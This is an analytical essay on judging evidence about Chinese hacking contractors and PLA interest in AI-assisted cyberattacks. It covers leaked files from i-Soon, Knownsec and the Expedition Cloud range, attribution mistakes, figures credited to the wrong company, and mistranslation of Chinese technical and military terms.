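The link to AI comes from experts The Record consulted. Dakota Cary, the China specialist who also commented on the i-Soon leak, thinks "the end goal is basically to facilitate the automation of offensive campaigns". Allar Vallaots, who helps run CR14, the Estonian cyber range that hosts a large NATO exercise, compares the idea to a chess computer, which tries out different scenarios and finds the best line of attack. In this view, an AI could eventually carry out the attack without human help.

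Their best evidence is how much importance the designers gave to the logs. According to The Record, the platform's main product is the recordings, not the skills that operators gain. That would be an odd priority if the customer wanted only to train people. It makes more sense if somebody planned to study the recordings systematically, and a computer is the obvious tool for that.

But there are also ordinary reasons to record everything. Instructors need recordings to explain mistakes, and commanders need them to decide which team is better. HarfangLab found extensive logging in almost all of i-Soon's platforms, where managers could review and score their employees' work, and saw this as a sign of micromanagement.

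Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 per cent of ranges whose owners plan to automate attacks record every action, and that 80 per cent of other attack ranges do too. Recording every action then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of a plan to automate, which would raise an analyst's probability of such a plan from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent. If treating the logs as the main product is strong evidence, the ratio might be 3, which would raise the same 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how unusual it is to treat logs as the main product, and someone who knew many other cyber ranges could help to settle it.

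Cary also connects the platform to a 2018 paper by the Chinese academic Li Jianhua. As Cary summarises it, the paper recommends copying target networks, isolating the range and practising attack and defence there. Hackers who had already explored a network could then rehearse on a copy and move quickly when they returned to the real one. This fits Expedition Cloud very well and supports the idea that the range is for rehearsal, but it doesn't show that the customer wanted AI to replace the operators.

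To turn the recordings into an AI that attacks on its own, the customer would have to link each recorded action to its result, so that a program could learn which choices worked. The customer would also have to train a model to imitate successful operators, or let one practise in the range by trial and error. The model would then have to succeed on real networks, which always differ somewhat from the copies. The published accounts of the files don't describe any of this work.

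It is unclear whether the exercises included active defenders. The Record found no specified role for them, but NetAskari's account of the design includes confrontations between "red" and "blue" teams, and blue teams normally defend. Without active defenders, an AI trained on the range might learn fast routes through a network but not how to avoid being caught. The Record also notes that real networks lack the fixed rules and clear result of chess.

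The experts' prediction has become more plausible since 2021, but for reasons unrelated to the files. Engineers no longer have to train a hacking model from scratch, since they can download one already trained on a great deal of material about software flaws. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to find targets and their weaknesses, fetch attack tools and start attacks without human intervention. The confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out manually. The case shows what a hacker can set up with available models, but this hacker may not work for the Chinese state.

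A range like Expedition Cloud would be a good place to test or train such a model, whatever its designers intended. A unit in Anhui sought a similar combination in 2025, when its tender asked for a cyber range compatible with DeepSeek. That tender is much better evidence of interest in AI-assisted attacks than anything published from the Expedition Cloud files.

### What silence about AI is worth

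Outsiders have seen the internal files of three hacking contractors and found hardly any AI in them. This is some evidence that Chinese hackers didn't use much AI in the years the files cover, but very little evidence about how much they use now.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two months before the i-Soon chats end. The Expedition Cloud design predates that release. Knownsec's newest files come from a year when even enthusiastic companies were mostly experimenting with generative AI.

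To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that i-Soon's hackers were using language models by January 2023, and a 60 per cent chance that somebody would mention it in the leaked chats if they were. No such mention has come to light, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 and the probability that they were using the models falls to about 4 per cent, which is a useful result.

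The lack of any mention in the leaked chats, however, barely lowers the probability that a contractor like i-Soon uses language models in 2026. Suppose the analyst thinks such use is 80 per cent likely, and that only one in twenty of the companies using the models now had started by January 2023. With the same 60 per cent chance of a mention, the chats would contain no mention 97 per cent of the time even if the contractor uses the models now. The probability therefore falls only from 80 per cent to about 79.5.

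All three leaks come from companies rather than military units or state research institutes. i-Soon's website listed mainly police departments as customers, and DomainTools describes the Ministry of Public Security as the most prominent client in the Knownsec material. The leaks therefore reveal more about police contractors than about the Cyberspace Force, which may have more money, stricter rules and different uses for AI.

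Leaks probably also come disproportionately from companies that are careless or have unhappy employees. i-Soon had both problems. According to HarfangLab, its staff discussed attacks and named victims over instant messages, and the company ran its own operations with the same malware it sold to customers. A more careful contractor is less likely to lose its files, and may well be better at other things too. But a careless company can be quick to adopt new tools, because nobody stops its employees from using them.

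Leaks that consist largely of sales brochures could instead overstate the use of AI at a time when customers were asking for it. A company that wants a contract has good reason to put "deep learning" in its brochure, whether or not the component does much. A future leak of documents from 2025 or 2026 will probably contain a lot of this material, with "large model" added to product names that didn't include it a few years earlier.

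### Why leaks are still worth reading

Some leaked files are still better evidence of capability than any tender or patent, because the people who wrote them had no reason to impress anyone. The most useful are chats, work logs and source code.

i-Soon's product documents, for instance, advertised software for controlling Linux computers. But in a chat between the chief executive and a senior employee, one of them mentioned a project that needed such a program, admitted that i-Soon didn't have one and suggested using an acquaintance's. HarfangLab concludes that the company probably obtained its Linux tool from partners. A reader with only the brochure would have credited i-Soon with the skill to build it.

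In another chat, i-Soon's staff discussed flaws that Chinese researchers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking competition. They expected the police ministry to pass some of these to provincial offices, and hoped to receive them. But they would get only demonstrations that a flaw existed, and turning one into a reliable attack takes time and skill. So they decided to wait until somebody else's finished attack spread, which no company would admit in a tender response.

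i-Soon also sold a cyber range, which the sales team complained was so short of updates that it made the company look bad. If outsiders had known only that a police department had bought this range, they might have assumed that its officers were training on something modern.

Leaked chats can also mislead, because employees exaggerate their grievances and managers may not know what the engineers have built. Still, a salesman's complaint about his company's product is usually more believable than his praise for it, because the complaint goes against his interest.

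The Expedition Cloud files are valuable because they cover several stages of one project. They contain the customer's requirements, the resulting design, some source code, an installation manual and the developers' reports on their work. The Record describes small corrections to the software and realistic debugging, which people rarely do for a system that exists only on paper. NetAskari also found that some computers whose addresses appear in the documents were still running in China. Together, these details are strong evidence that CyberPeace built at least much of the system, but not that operators used it to prepare a real attack.

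Cary contrasted this with procurement records: "We don't see the purchase order, but we see what they built." With most PLA tenders, outsiders see the purchase order but not what was built.

The ideal leak for studying AI use would contain ordinary work chats from the past year or two. People who use language models all day complain when the models are slow, refuse a request or invent an answer. A few hundred such messages from a hacking contractor would show which models its staff used, for which tasks and how well they worked. If the chats never mentioned AI, that would be much stronger evidence that the staff didn't use it than the lack of any mention in files from 2021 or 2022.

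## How do documents and figures get attached to the wrong company or agency?

A genuine leaked file can be credited to the wrong company. This probably happened to a set of figures that news outlets attributed to i-Soon in 2024 and to Knownsec in 2025.

In February 2024 the Washington Post described a spreadsheet in the i-Soon files that listed 80 overseas targets the company's hackers appeared to have breached. For some of them, the spreadsheet also gave the amount of data taken. The Day ran the same story as *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort*. In November 2025 TechRadar and Hackread's *Chinese Tech Firm Leak Reportedly Exposes State Linked Hacking* reported almost exactly the same figures but attributed them to Knownsec.

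Reports on i-Soon and Knownsec also both describe a malicious power bank. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted researchers at the security company SentinelOne, who had found pictures in the i-Soon files of a tool that looked like a power bank but passed a victim's data to the hackers. TechRadar and Hackread both list a malicious power bank among Knownsec's tools.

| Detail | i-Soon, reported in February 2024 | Knownsec, reported in November 2025 |
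|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets in a spreadsheet | 80 | 80 |
| Immigration data from India | 95.2 GB | 95 GB |
| Call logs from LG U Plus, a South Korean phone company | 3 TB | 3 TB |
| Road or transport data from Taiwan | 459 GB | 459 GB |
| Spying device disguised as a power bank | Yes | Yes |

Most accounts of the Knownsec leak trace back to Mrxn, the Chinese blog behind TechRadar's and Sharwood's stories, so the same figures in six places may come from only one source. Hackread also credits Mrxn, and CertPro (2025) reposted an excerpt containing the figures from Sharwood's story in The Register. Risky Bulletin cites Mrxn and NetAskari, and Red Hot Cyber's *Vault7 with a Chinese twist* (2025) also mentions Mrxn. Chinascope's *Major Leak Exposes Chinese Cyber Contractor’s Global Hacking Operations* relied on a longer chain of sources, taking its account from the Epoch Times and attributing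 the figures to a site called Cyber Press.

### Mix-up, shared list or coincidence?

Coincidence is very unlikely. Two contractors could both break into the same phone company, but they would hardly steal matching amounts of data from it and also from targets in India and Taiwan.

The two companies could have worked from the same list of targets. Risky Business' *The I-Soon data leak* describes a sign that government agencies sent target lists to i-Soon and several other contractors. HarfangLab found a note in the i-Soon files that another contractor had already taken the British Foreign Office. But such a list would give names, while the matching figures are mostly sizes.

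*The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a study by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, explains where such sizes come from. i-Soon's list of operations had ten columns, including the date and the size of the sample taken from each victim. The company sent samples to customers, who could then order the full data or turn it down. The spreadsheet was a list of data for sale, and an agency handing out assignments would have had no reason to include sample sizes.

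Knownsec could also have bought the data. DomainTools thinks some of Knownsec's huge collection came from purchases, and i-Soon would sell to almost anyone in the business. A bought copy would be the same size as the original. But if Knownsec bought the data, it didn't break into LG U Plus, and the reports still credit it with a skill it hadn't shown.

The most likely explanation is that someone writing about Knownsec mixed in details from i-Soon. DomainTools' inventory of Knownsec's stolen data lists LinkedIn users in Brazil and South Africa, Yahoo accounts in Taiwan and Facebook users in India. StealthMole's *KnownSec Leak* (2025), which examines only the Indian material, found it in two places, neither of which concerns immigration: a data set labelled "shoppingmessage" and the database of foreign infrastructure.

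The main reason for doubt is that Resecurity, which says it acquired the complete set of files, repeats the figures. But it gives them in an opening summary that it probably took from the press. The summary's wording is very close to TechRadar's, and both refer to "transport data" from Taiwan, while The Register wrote "road planning files". Where Resecurity describes particular documents, it discusses other data, such as lists that mention a Taiwanese email provider and a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets.

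Some of the coverage mixes real Knownsec material with the doubtful figures. Chinascope and Risky Bulletin list the Indian immigration records alongside Taiwanese Yahoo passwords and Brazilian LinkedIn data, both of which DomainTools saw in the leaked images. Whoever wrote the first version had probably seen some genuine samples.

No correction seems to have appeared, and TechRadar's article still carried the figures in May 2026. The Knownsec figures match the i-Soon figures, and the i-Soon version came first. The evidence strongly suggests that the Knownsec version is a mistake, but doesn't prove it. Anyone who has all 12,000 files could probably settle that in an afternoon by looking for the spreadsheet. It is unknown whether the mistake began with Mrxn or with somebody Mrxn copied.

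Based on these figures, Risky Bulletin suggested that Knownsec had collected the data from "leaky servers" it found while mapping the internet. That is a sensible guess, since Knownsec owns ZoomEye. But if the data came from i-Soon, which relied mostly on phishing, the guess is probably wrong about both the method and the company. An analyst who accepted both sets of reports would also count two contractors able to take a phone company's call logs, when the evidence supports only one.

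### Who ordered Expedition Cloud?

CyberPeace built the Expedition Cloud cyber range, but The Record reports that the files do not identify which authority commissioned it. Experts told The Record that the buyer could have been a PLA unit or a regional bureau of the MPS or MSS, and that CyberPeace might have sold the platform to several customers.

Botcrawl's *Leaked Documents Reveal How Chinese Hackers Train for Global Cyber Attacks* states as fact that the range was "built for China's Ministry of Public Security", but cites no document that names the ministry. Botcrawl is more careful elsewhere, and notes that the files contain no evidence of live attacks from the platform.

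The wording of the requirements points, if anywhere, towards the military. The range copies the networks of countries that the files call "operational opponents" in particular "directions". Those are terms that armed forces use in planning and police forces mostly don't. Copying power and transport networks also makes more sense for a wartime attack than for a criminal investigation.

This is still weak evidence. Imagine an analyst who starts by giving the PLA, the MSS and the MPS equal chances, and who thinks such a request is three times as likely to come from the PLA as from either ministry. The analyst would end up with 60 per cent for the PLA and 20 per cent for each ministry, so even the best guess would be wrong two times in five. (The 3 is invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility of several buyers.)

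The Record's experts think a range like this could help automate attacks, so if Botcrawl is wrong, its readers will mistakenly think the police are preparing automated sabotage abroad and may underestimate whoever is really doing it.

### One contractor, many customers

Knowing which contractor carried out a hack is often not enough to identify the agency behind it. The contractor i-Soon had customers in the police, state security and the military. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) found that i-Soon's work for the police included attacks on foreign governments and phone companies. Analysts may previously have assumed that such work was for the Ministry of State Security, so an intrusion they attributed to the ministry could have been bought by a provincial police department.

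Sometimes no agency had asked for the hack. In December 2021 i-Soon claimed to have broken into the internal network of the Tibetan government in exile, and its staff looked for a buyer. They found an interested client 37 minutes later, according to The Day. Another time, a state security bureau in southern China asked what the company had on Hong Kong, and an employee suggested emails from Malaysia instead.

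Attempts to sell stolen data sometimes failed. Risky Business describes a chat in which someone tries to sell data from Jens Stoltenberg, then the head of NATO. The buyers had looked at a sample and weren't interested, even at a lower price. An outsider who found only the theft would reasonably have concluded that a Chinese agency wanted the data.

Customer lists can mislead because a contractor's clients don't all buy the same thing. Resecurity's list of possible Knownsec clients includes the police ministry, but also the central bank, the national grid company and Tsinghua University. Knownsec sells website protection, which many of these clients probably bought, so Tsinghua's presence on the list is very weak evidence that the university hacks anyone.

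Analysts can also identify a customer with more certainty than their evidence supports. DomainTools writes in one paragraph that Knownsec has a "shadow organization" working for the PLA and the MSS. Two paragraphs later, it describes the main clients as police bureaus, defence research institutes and "likely the MSS". The second description is safer to cite because it presents the MSS link as likely rather than certain.

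### Tools that change hands

Investigators often identify hackers by the malware they use. This is less reliable when different hackers get their malware from the same supplier.

Recorded Future has tracked more than thirteen Chinese groups using ShadowPad, a program that gives hackers lasting access to a Windows computer. It concludes from screenshots in the i-Soon manuals that i-Soon was very likely selling access to ShadowPad. If fourteen groups used it equally often, the chance that any particular group was responsible for a copy found on a victim's machine would be one in fourteen.

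How the malware is packaged can narrow this down. The screenshots match a version disguised with a packing method called ScatterBee, whose main user was a group that Recorded Future calls RedHotel. This match points to RedHotel much more strongly than ShadowPad alone does, though i-Soon could have sold this version too.

Shared tools make it hard to tell whether an agency built a capability or bought it. A police bureau can license and use ShadowPad without employing anyone who could write it. If the bureau later licenses an AI tool that finds weak points in a network, outsiders who see the attacks may think its officers built the tool. The bureau would have a real capability, but might lose it if the supplier went bankrupt or stopped sending updates.

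According to BfV's *Die i-Soon-Leaks*, another part of the German study, reports of newly discovered software flaws go into databases that all the relevant Chinese security bodies can use. Two agencies that attack the same obscure flaw in the same week may therefore have no connection beyond those databases.

### Three groups, one company

Security researchers sort intrusions into threat groups, sets of attacks that seem to share an operator. Before the leak, Recorded Future tracked three groups that it now thinks were probably teams within i-Soon. RedAlpha stole passwords through fake login pages, POISON CARP attacked the phones of Tibetans, and RedHotel broke into the networks of governments and companies. Researchers had treated them as separate because they worked differently.

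That was a reasonable mistake, since a company can have a phone team and a network team that share little except an employer. But it made one contractor look like three organisations, each with a narrow speciality. Anyone relying on that picture would have overcounted Chinese hacking groups and underestimated what any one of them could do.

Security companies also give the same group different names. Recorded Future lists ten other names for RedHotel, including Earth Lusca, Fishmonger and Charcoal Typhoon, and two more for RedAlpha. About fifteen names therefore refer at least partly to the work of a single firm. Recorded Future counted 159 employees of that firm in the leaked material, which is more than twice HarfangLab's estimate but still small for this industry.

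Researchers can make the opposite mistake and merge separate groups. Many have equated POISON CARP with a group called Evil Eye. Recorded Future notes that the two are probably distinct and had access to tools from the same supplier.

In February 2024, days before the i-Soon leak, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that the group labelled Charcoal Typhoon had used OpenAI's models to research companies and security tools, debug code and write text probably meant for phishing. If Charcoal Typhoon is largely RedHotel, and RedHotel is an i-Soon team, then i-Soon's hackers were probably using language models by then. The leaked chats end in January 2023, so they couldn't have shown this if it began later. The conclusion depends on both links, however, and researchers describe Charcoal Typhoon and RedHotel as overlapping labels from two companies, which may not cover exactly the same people.

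### Cover numbers and new names

Unlike company leaks, military tenders may identify the buyer only by a five-digit cover number, which the PLA gives many of its units for public use. Readers then have to work out whether the unit hacks foreign networks, defends Chinese ones or repairs radios.

Researchers have identified some of these units. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced a hacking group to the part of Shanghai where Unit 61398 had its headquarters, and concluded that the group was the unit. A year later a US indictment named five of the unit's officers. Most cover numbers have received far less attention.

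When a notice gives only a province or city, readers may be tempted to credit the purchase to the best-known unit there. Hefei, the capital of Anhui, has a military college that teaches electronic warfare. A request from Hefei for a cyber range could come from the college or from an operational unit, and the two would probably use it very differently. Crediting the college's teaching equipment to a hacking unit would make the unit seem better prepared than it was.

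Searches by name can also miss contracts signed before the reorganisation of April 2024. A search for "Cyberspace Force" would miss the 2022 contract between Sitonholy and a Guangdong unit that now belongs to the force. A chart built from such searches would show the force buying nothing before 2024 and a great deal afterwards, though much of that apparent growth could come from the change of name.

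Attributing every old Strategic Support Force purchase to the Cyberspace Force would also be wrong, because the old service ran the military's space operations too and some of its AI purchases were probably for satellite work. Counting those as cyber purchases would overstate how well equipped the hackers were. To avoid both errors, an analyst has to follow each unit through the reorganisation by its address, its cover number (if that hasn't changed) or the contact details in its notices.

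### Records that have settled cases

Recorded Future's case for linking the three groups to i-Soon is convincing because it uses several independent kinds of records.

Shared infrastructure can lead to wrong attributions because many unrelated customers can rent space on the same server. In a chat from January 2023, i-Soon employees mention the IP address of a server that had earlier hosted a website listed in a report on POISON CARP by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. That match alone would be suggestive at best. The link to i-Soon is stronger because a second website from the same report had shared a server with a site whose name included "isooncloud", and the person who registered that site had the same name as an i-Soon executive.

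Recorded Future also used company records to link RedAlpha to i-Soon. It had already tied an online persona called Liang Guodong to RedAlpha's fake login pages. It then found that a man of that name had been a partner in a Chengdu company founded by i-Soon's chief executive. The company had the same address as i-Soon's Chengdu office, listed the email address of i-Soon's finance manager as a contact and owned 6.45 per cent of i-Soon. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a different man with the same name had all these connections.

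The most persuasive evidence is an observation Recorded Future made before the leak. In May 2021 it saw data apparently flowing from Nepal Telecom to a server that RedHotel controlled, and the leaked files mention data taken from Nepal Telecom that same month. Recorded Future couldn't have adjusted its earlier observation to fit the leak, and a forger who wanted to frame i-Soon would have had to know about the observation.

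Court records linked i-Soon to Chengdu 404, a company that US prosecutors have tied to the hacking group APT41, before any files leaked. Chengdu 404 had sued i-Soon over a software contract, and SOCRadar points out that the dispute drew attention to the connection in 2023. The leaked chats later confirmed that the two firms did business and that i-Soon was late in paying more than a million yuan.

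The American indictment of Chengdu 404 helped to identify one of i-Soon's products. Manuals from i-Soon show a control program for Linux malware with the internal name "TreadStone", which also appears in the indictment. This is very good evidence that the two companies used the same malware, but it doesn't prove that i-Soon was APT41, because the chats suggest that i-Soon got its Linux tool from a partner.

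Indictments can also tie a contractor to an agency, which shared servers rarely do, but the defendants' roles need checking because some may not be employees of the contractor. Risky Bulletin reported that the United States had indicted ten i-Soon employees. ThreatCluster's *I-SOON* describes charges against twelve Chinese nationals, two of them government officers, for intrusions at the behest of the MPS. If Risky Bulletin's ten include the two officers, only eight were employees. The officers are the most useful defendants for attribution because they connect the company's work to the people who ordered it. An indictment is still only an accusation, and it covers only the operations that prosecutors chose to charge.

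Without such records, researchers may not even agree on the country. Another leak exposed the files of a hacker known as "Kim". DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* treats the material as North Korean, while Intel 471's *The Phrack Leak* points out that Kim's working hours would also suit someone in China, which is only an hour behind Korea, and that Kim seems to take Chinese public holidays off. The files include Korean text, but some of it is in logs of password changes that may come from a victim's computers. The holidays seem to be the better clue, since any hacker who breaks into Korean networks can easily get Korean files, but one outside China has less reason to stop work for the Dragon Boat Festival. However, the holidays might show only where Kim lives, not which government Kim works for.

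## What goes wrong in translation?

Most foreign readers see these documents only in English. Translators sometimes get the Chinese wrong, and at least one such mistake ended up in a published US intelligence assessment. They can also translate a phrase correctly but use English words that suggest more than the Chinese does. This problem is harder to catch because comparing the two texts reveals no mistake.

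### How "should" became "will"

In March 2005 the US Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC) published a report on threats to American satellites. It highlighted a quotation from "Liying Zhan" of the Langfang Army Missile Academy, who had apparently written that China would watch foreign satellite technology "while actively developing ASAT [anti-satellite] systems". This was the report's most specific statement about China's intentions for such weapons.

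NASIC didn't cite the original. In *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China*, Kulacki and Wright (2005) describe searching eight Chinese databases for it. They found 182 publications from the academy, none by anyone called Zhan but six by an instructor called Zhang Liying. One of these, a 2004 article with two co-authors, ended with a sentence so similar that they assume the article was NASIC's source. In their translation, China "also should actively develop anti-satellite weapons" and follow arms control talks, so that it could decide in time how to respond.

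*Zhang Liying* (2005), a post by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk, gives some of the Chinese wording and a second distorted quotation.

| Chinese | NASIC's English | Closer English | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 应 | will | should | Advice became a plan |
| 军备控制 | military use of space | arms control | Hid the authors' interest in diplomacy |
| 对策 | left out | response | Hid that China had yet to decide |
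| 空间对抗 | space wars | space conflict | Made a dull sentence alarming |

Even a perfect translation of the article would have been poor evidence of Chinese policy, because the academy mainly trained junior artillery officers and had closed eight months before NASIC's report appeared. When Lewis and Kulacki showed the article to space scientists at a leading Beijing university, the scientists giggled and compared the academy to a community college.

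But NASIC was right that China was developing these weapons. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. Finding a mistranslation removes one reason to believe a claim but doesn't make the claim false. Kulacki and Wright said explicitly that they weren't judging whether China had such a programme.

It is also unclear how far the error spread. In July 2005 the Pentagon wrote, without giving evidence, that China "plans to field" anti-satellite weapons. Kulacki and Wright suggest NASIC's report as a possible source but don't establish the link.

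In a tender specification, 应 means "shall", as in "the system shall detect intrusions". Chinese specifications often omit it and list functions after the verb 支持 ("support"), with no subject. A translator then has to choose between "supports" and "must support", and choosing "supports" turns a requirement into a description of a product that may not exist.

Analysts who read too little Chinese material can also underestimate China. In 2000 the Pentagon reported that nobody had identified a specific Chinese programme for anti-satellite lasers. Kulacki (2006), in *Lost in Translation*, found 50 Chinese articles from the period the report covered that mentioned both lasers and anti-satellite weapons. In one, a technician at a research institute in Jinzhou compared an American laser with Chinese work in enough detail to suggest that China had tested similar technology by April 1999. Kulacki thinks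 US analysts missed the article because they concentrated on military journals and newspapers.

Kulacki also describes a case where better translation wouldn't have helped. A US government service translated two Hong Kong newspaper articles about a Chinese "parasite satellite" that could attach to an enemy's satellite and destroy it. The Pentagon referred to the articles in its 2003 and 2004 reports on China's military. The articles were close copies of a post on the personal website of a self-described military enthusiast in a small town in Anhui.

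### Words that affect judgments of cyber AI

Six Chinese terms cause many of the translation problems in documents about hacking and AI. Each has one translation that makes a purchase sound advanced or aggressive and another that makes it sound routine.

| Chinese | Stronger reading | Weaker reading | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 智能 | AI, intelligent | smart, automated | Whether the product learns or follows fixed rules |
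| 智慧 | intelligence | smart, as in 智慧校园, "smart campus" | Whether the buyer wants military AI or a building with sensors |
| 大模型 | large language model | any large AI model | Whether the system can write text or code |
| 渗透 | infiltration | penetration testing | Whether the network's owner has agreed |
| 攻防 | offensive operations | attack and defence, often as an exercise | Whether the buyer plans to attack anyone |
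| 武器 | weapon | hacking tool | How much harm the software can do |

智能 appears in the Chinese words for both artificial intelligence (人工智能) and smartphone (智能手机). Datenna translates 智慧 as "intelligence", which can confuse readers because the English word also means spying, for which Chinese has a separate word, 情报. Haver cites a Chinese article under the title "Intelligent Intelligence Fusion Summary", where "Intelligent" translates 智能 and "Intelligence" translates 情报. A reader who saw only "intelligence system" in a translated tender couldn't tell whether the buyer was a spy agency or wanted a smart device.

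Datenna also describes a military security programme called "Wisdom Rock". The Chinese name, 智慧磐石, could just as well be translated as "Smart Bedrock", which suits a programme for guarding bases much better.

大模型 ("large model") is hard to translate because its meaning depends on the product. Huawei uses the term for its Pangu weather model, which produces forecasts and can't hold a conversation. Haver therefore counted a "large model" as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. An August 2024 article in the PLA's newspaper meets this standard because it discusses large models that write intelligence briefs. A notice that specified only "a large model for network security" would not, because the buyer might want a model that classifies traffic.

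The rule suits a study that presents examples, but it would make a count too low. By 2025 most buyers who wrote 大模型 without further detail probably meant a language model, and the rule would exclude many of them. Probasco and colleagues quote a request for "large foundation models" that would handle video, images, speech, text and code. Calling that system a language model would be partly right but leave out most of what the unit wanted.

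渗透 originally meant liquid seeping through something. Chinese officials use it for infiltration by foreign spies, and security companies use it in 渗透测试, "penetration testing", attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A search for the word in military tenders would also return drinking water purifiers, because 反渗透, literally "anti-penetration", means reverse osmosis. Even when the word clearly refers to hacking, the software may be the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed, so translating 渗透 as "penetration testing" can make a tool sound more innocent than it is.

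攻防 combines the words for attack and defence. Chinese universities teach courses in 网络攻防, "network attack and defence", to ordinary computing students. The Ministry of Public Security runs large annual exercises, usually called 攻防演练, in which authorised teams attack Chinese networks while the owners defend them. Translating 攻防 as "offensive" leaves out the defensive half of the term. But the term doesn't prove harmless intentions either, because people who learn to attack in an exercise can later attack a real network.

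Chinese writers use 武器 ("weapon") for both missiles and software. In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the US National Security Agency of using 41 cyber "weapons", including a program for capturing passwords, against a university in Xi'an. The 武器 listed in a leaked Chinese file may therefore include similar tools, as the "cyber weapons" in the Knownsec files apparently did.

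Ordinary words can shift just as far in translation. Haver renders 优势 in the title of the August 2024 article as "opportunities", though it normally means "advantages". A more famous dispute involves the same word. In an English version of one of his speeches, Xi Jinping hoped for a future where China would "have the dominant position", but the Chinese phrase is 赢得优势, "gain the advantage". The US State Department relied partly on that English version when it concluded in 2020 that China sought global hegemony. *Translation Matters*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, examines how much influence the rendering has had. "Dominant position" makes China sound far more threatening than "opportunities" does, though both translate the same word.

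Readers can also misunderstand a correct translation because they don't know the field. In October 2024, researchers at Shanghai University published a paper on using a quantum computer against three encryption algorithms. The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2024) quotes them as calling it "the first practical attack" of its kind. Cryptographers use "attack" for any method that gains some advantage against a cipher, even if it can't recover a single message. News readers took it to mean that the cipher had been broken. In *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems*, Schneier (2024) rejected one headline's claim that Chinese scientists had cracked "Military-Grade Encryption". He thought the news article behind the scare "wasn't bad", so much of the exaggeration probably came after the work was already in English.

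### Two readings of "intelligent attack"

The Anhui tender for a cyber range has all of these ambiguities. McFaul and Bresnick quote its "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions only in English. The original Chinese terms are probably 智能攻击 and 智能渗透, but that is a guess.

The English translation could describe either a tool that trainees use or an automated attacker that they try to keep out. In the more aggressive reading, "penetration" means breaking into an opponent's systems, and a language model would find the weaknesses and choose how to get in.

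On the milder reading, "penetration" means authorised testing of the PLA's own networks, and "intelligent" might mean only that the automated opponent varied its moves. The DeepSeek requirement makes it likely that a language model had some role, but that role could have been answering trainees' questions or marking their work.

The name of the system, "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", gives a small clue. "Professional" probably translates 专业, which also means a speciality or a university major. "Capability generation" is probably 能力生成, a stiff military phrase for building up skills. A freer translation would be "support system for training cybersecurity specialists". (The 生成 in that phrase also appears in the Chinese for generative AI, 生成式人工智能, so an English reader could easily see AI in a title that doesn't mention it.)

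The full Chinese text could make the meaning clearer than the title does. The milder reading becomes more likely if 测试 ("testing") follows 渗透, and the more aggressive one becomes more likely if the notice lists the two functions among the tools that trainees operate. Until somebody publishes that text, the English supports little more than the claim that the unit wanted AI to play some part in attack training.

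### What machine translation changed

When the i-Soon files appeared in February 2024, machine translation let people who knew no Chinese start reading them at once. SentinelLabs' *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024) explains that this allowed many more analysts to scan the files and share what they found, work that would previously have fallen to a few experienced China specialists. HarfangLab thought the leak set a new standard for how damaging a foreign-language leak could be.

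When more people read the files, they find more, but they also make more mistakes that a specialist would avoid. SentinelLabs expected that understanding the relationships between the companies, agencies and people in the files would still require expertise. Some passages are unclear even to experts. Recorded Future found organisations named in the i-Soon files that could have been victims, future targets or neither. Chinese verbs have no tense, and people writing to colleagues leave out what they both already know. A machine translator will usually produce a definite English sentence anyway, so the reader may never learn that the original was vague.

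Probasco and colleagues used machine translation on a larger scale. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated the title and text of each of their 9,000 AI-related notices and extracted the main details. They then reviewed a large subset by hand and consulted the original Chinese for the notices they analysed. They also checked the accuracy of a subset of the translations but don't report an error rate.

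Checking the original Chinese before quoting a notice will catch a missing "should", a dropped clause or "arms control" rendered as something else. This check works less well for notices that nobody quotes. If a poor translation makes a request for a hacking tool look like routine maintenance, a reviewer may skip it and never see the Chinese. Such errors would make the PLA's interest in cyber AI look smaller than it is.

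Checking a translation against the Chinese also won't resolve an ambiguity in the original. "Intelligent" is a faithful translation of 智能, so a checker would approve it, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the system used AI.

Calling different kinds of Chinese procurement notice "RFPs" also hides a clue about whether a product will be delivered. Probasco and colleagues use the label for several kinds, including 公开招标 (an open tender) and 询价 (a request for quotations). China's Government Procurement Law reserves 询价 for standard goods that are in plentiful supply at fairly steady prices. If the PLA uses the term in the same way, a 询价 notice suggests that the product already exists and that the unit will probably get it.

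### How accurate is it now?

Two recent tests measured machine translation of difficult text between Chinese and English, though neither focused on cyber documents. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems on 10,000 hard passages from twelve fields. On the 833 military passages, another AI model gave the translations an average score of about 88 out of 100 for overall quality. But the systems produced the expected English or Chinese term only 54 per cent of the time.

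The second figure counts a translation as correct only if it contains the exact term in the answer key, so "breaking into networks" would fail where the key had "network intrusion". Some of the nearly half of terms that failed may therefore have been acceptable. Li and colleagues call the measure a lower bound, and they deliberately chose hard passages. The gap between the two scores is the useful result, because it shows that a translation can read well and still not use the words a specialist would.

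In *DiscoX* (2025), Zhao, Wen and colleagues tested translation of longer texts, averaging about 1,700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A professional translator scored 80 out of 100, GPT-5 scored 77 and GPT-4.1 scored 50. GPT-4.1 would probably have scored higher on ordinary tenders, because the test included only texts on which two leading models made many mistakes, and the models did better into English than into Chinese. But a smaller version of GPT-4.1 translated the PLA's notices. With GPT-5 or a newer model, which is probably better still, CSET could now get noticeably better translations of the same notices at little cost.

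Small error rates also add up. If a model translates each technical term correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten terms in a tender right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why a good average score gives little assurance when an argument depends on one phrase.

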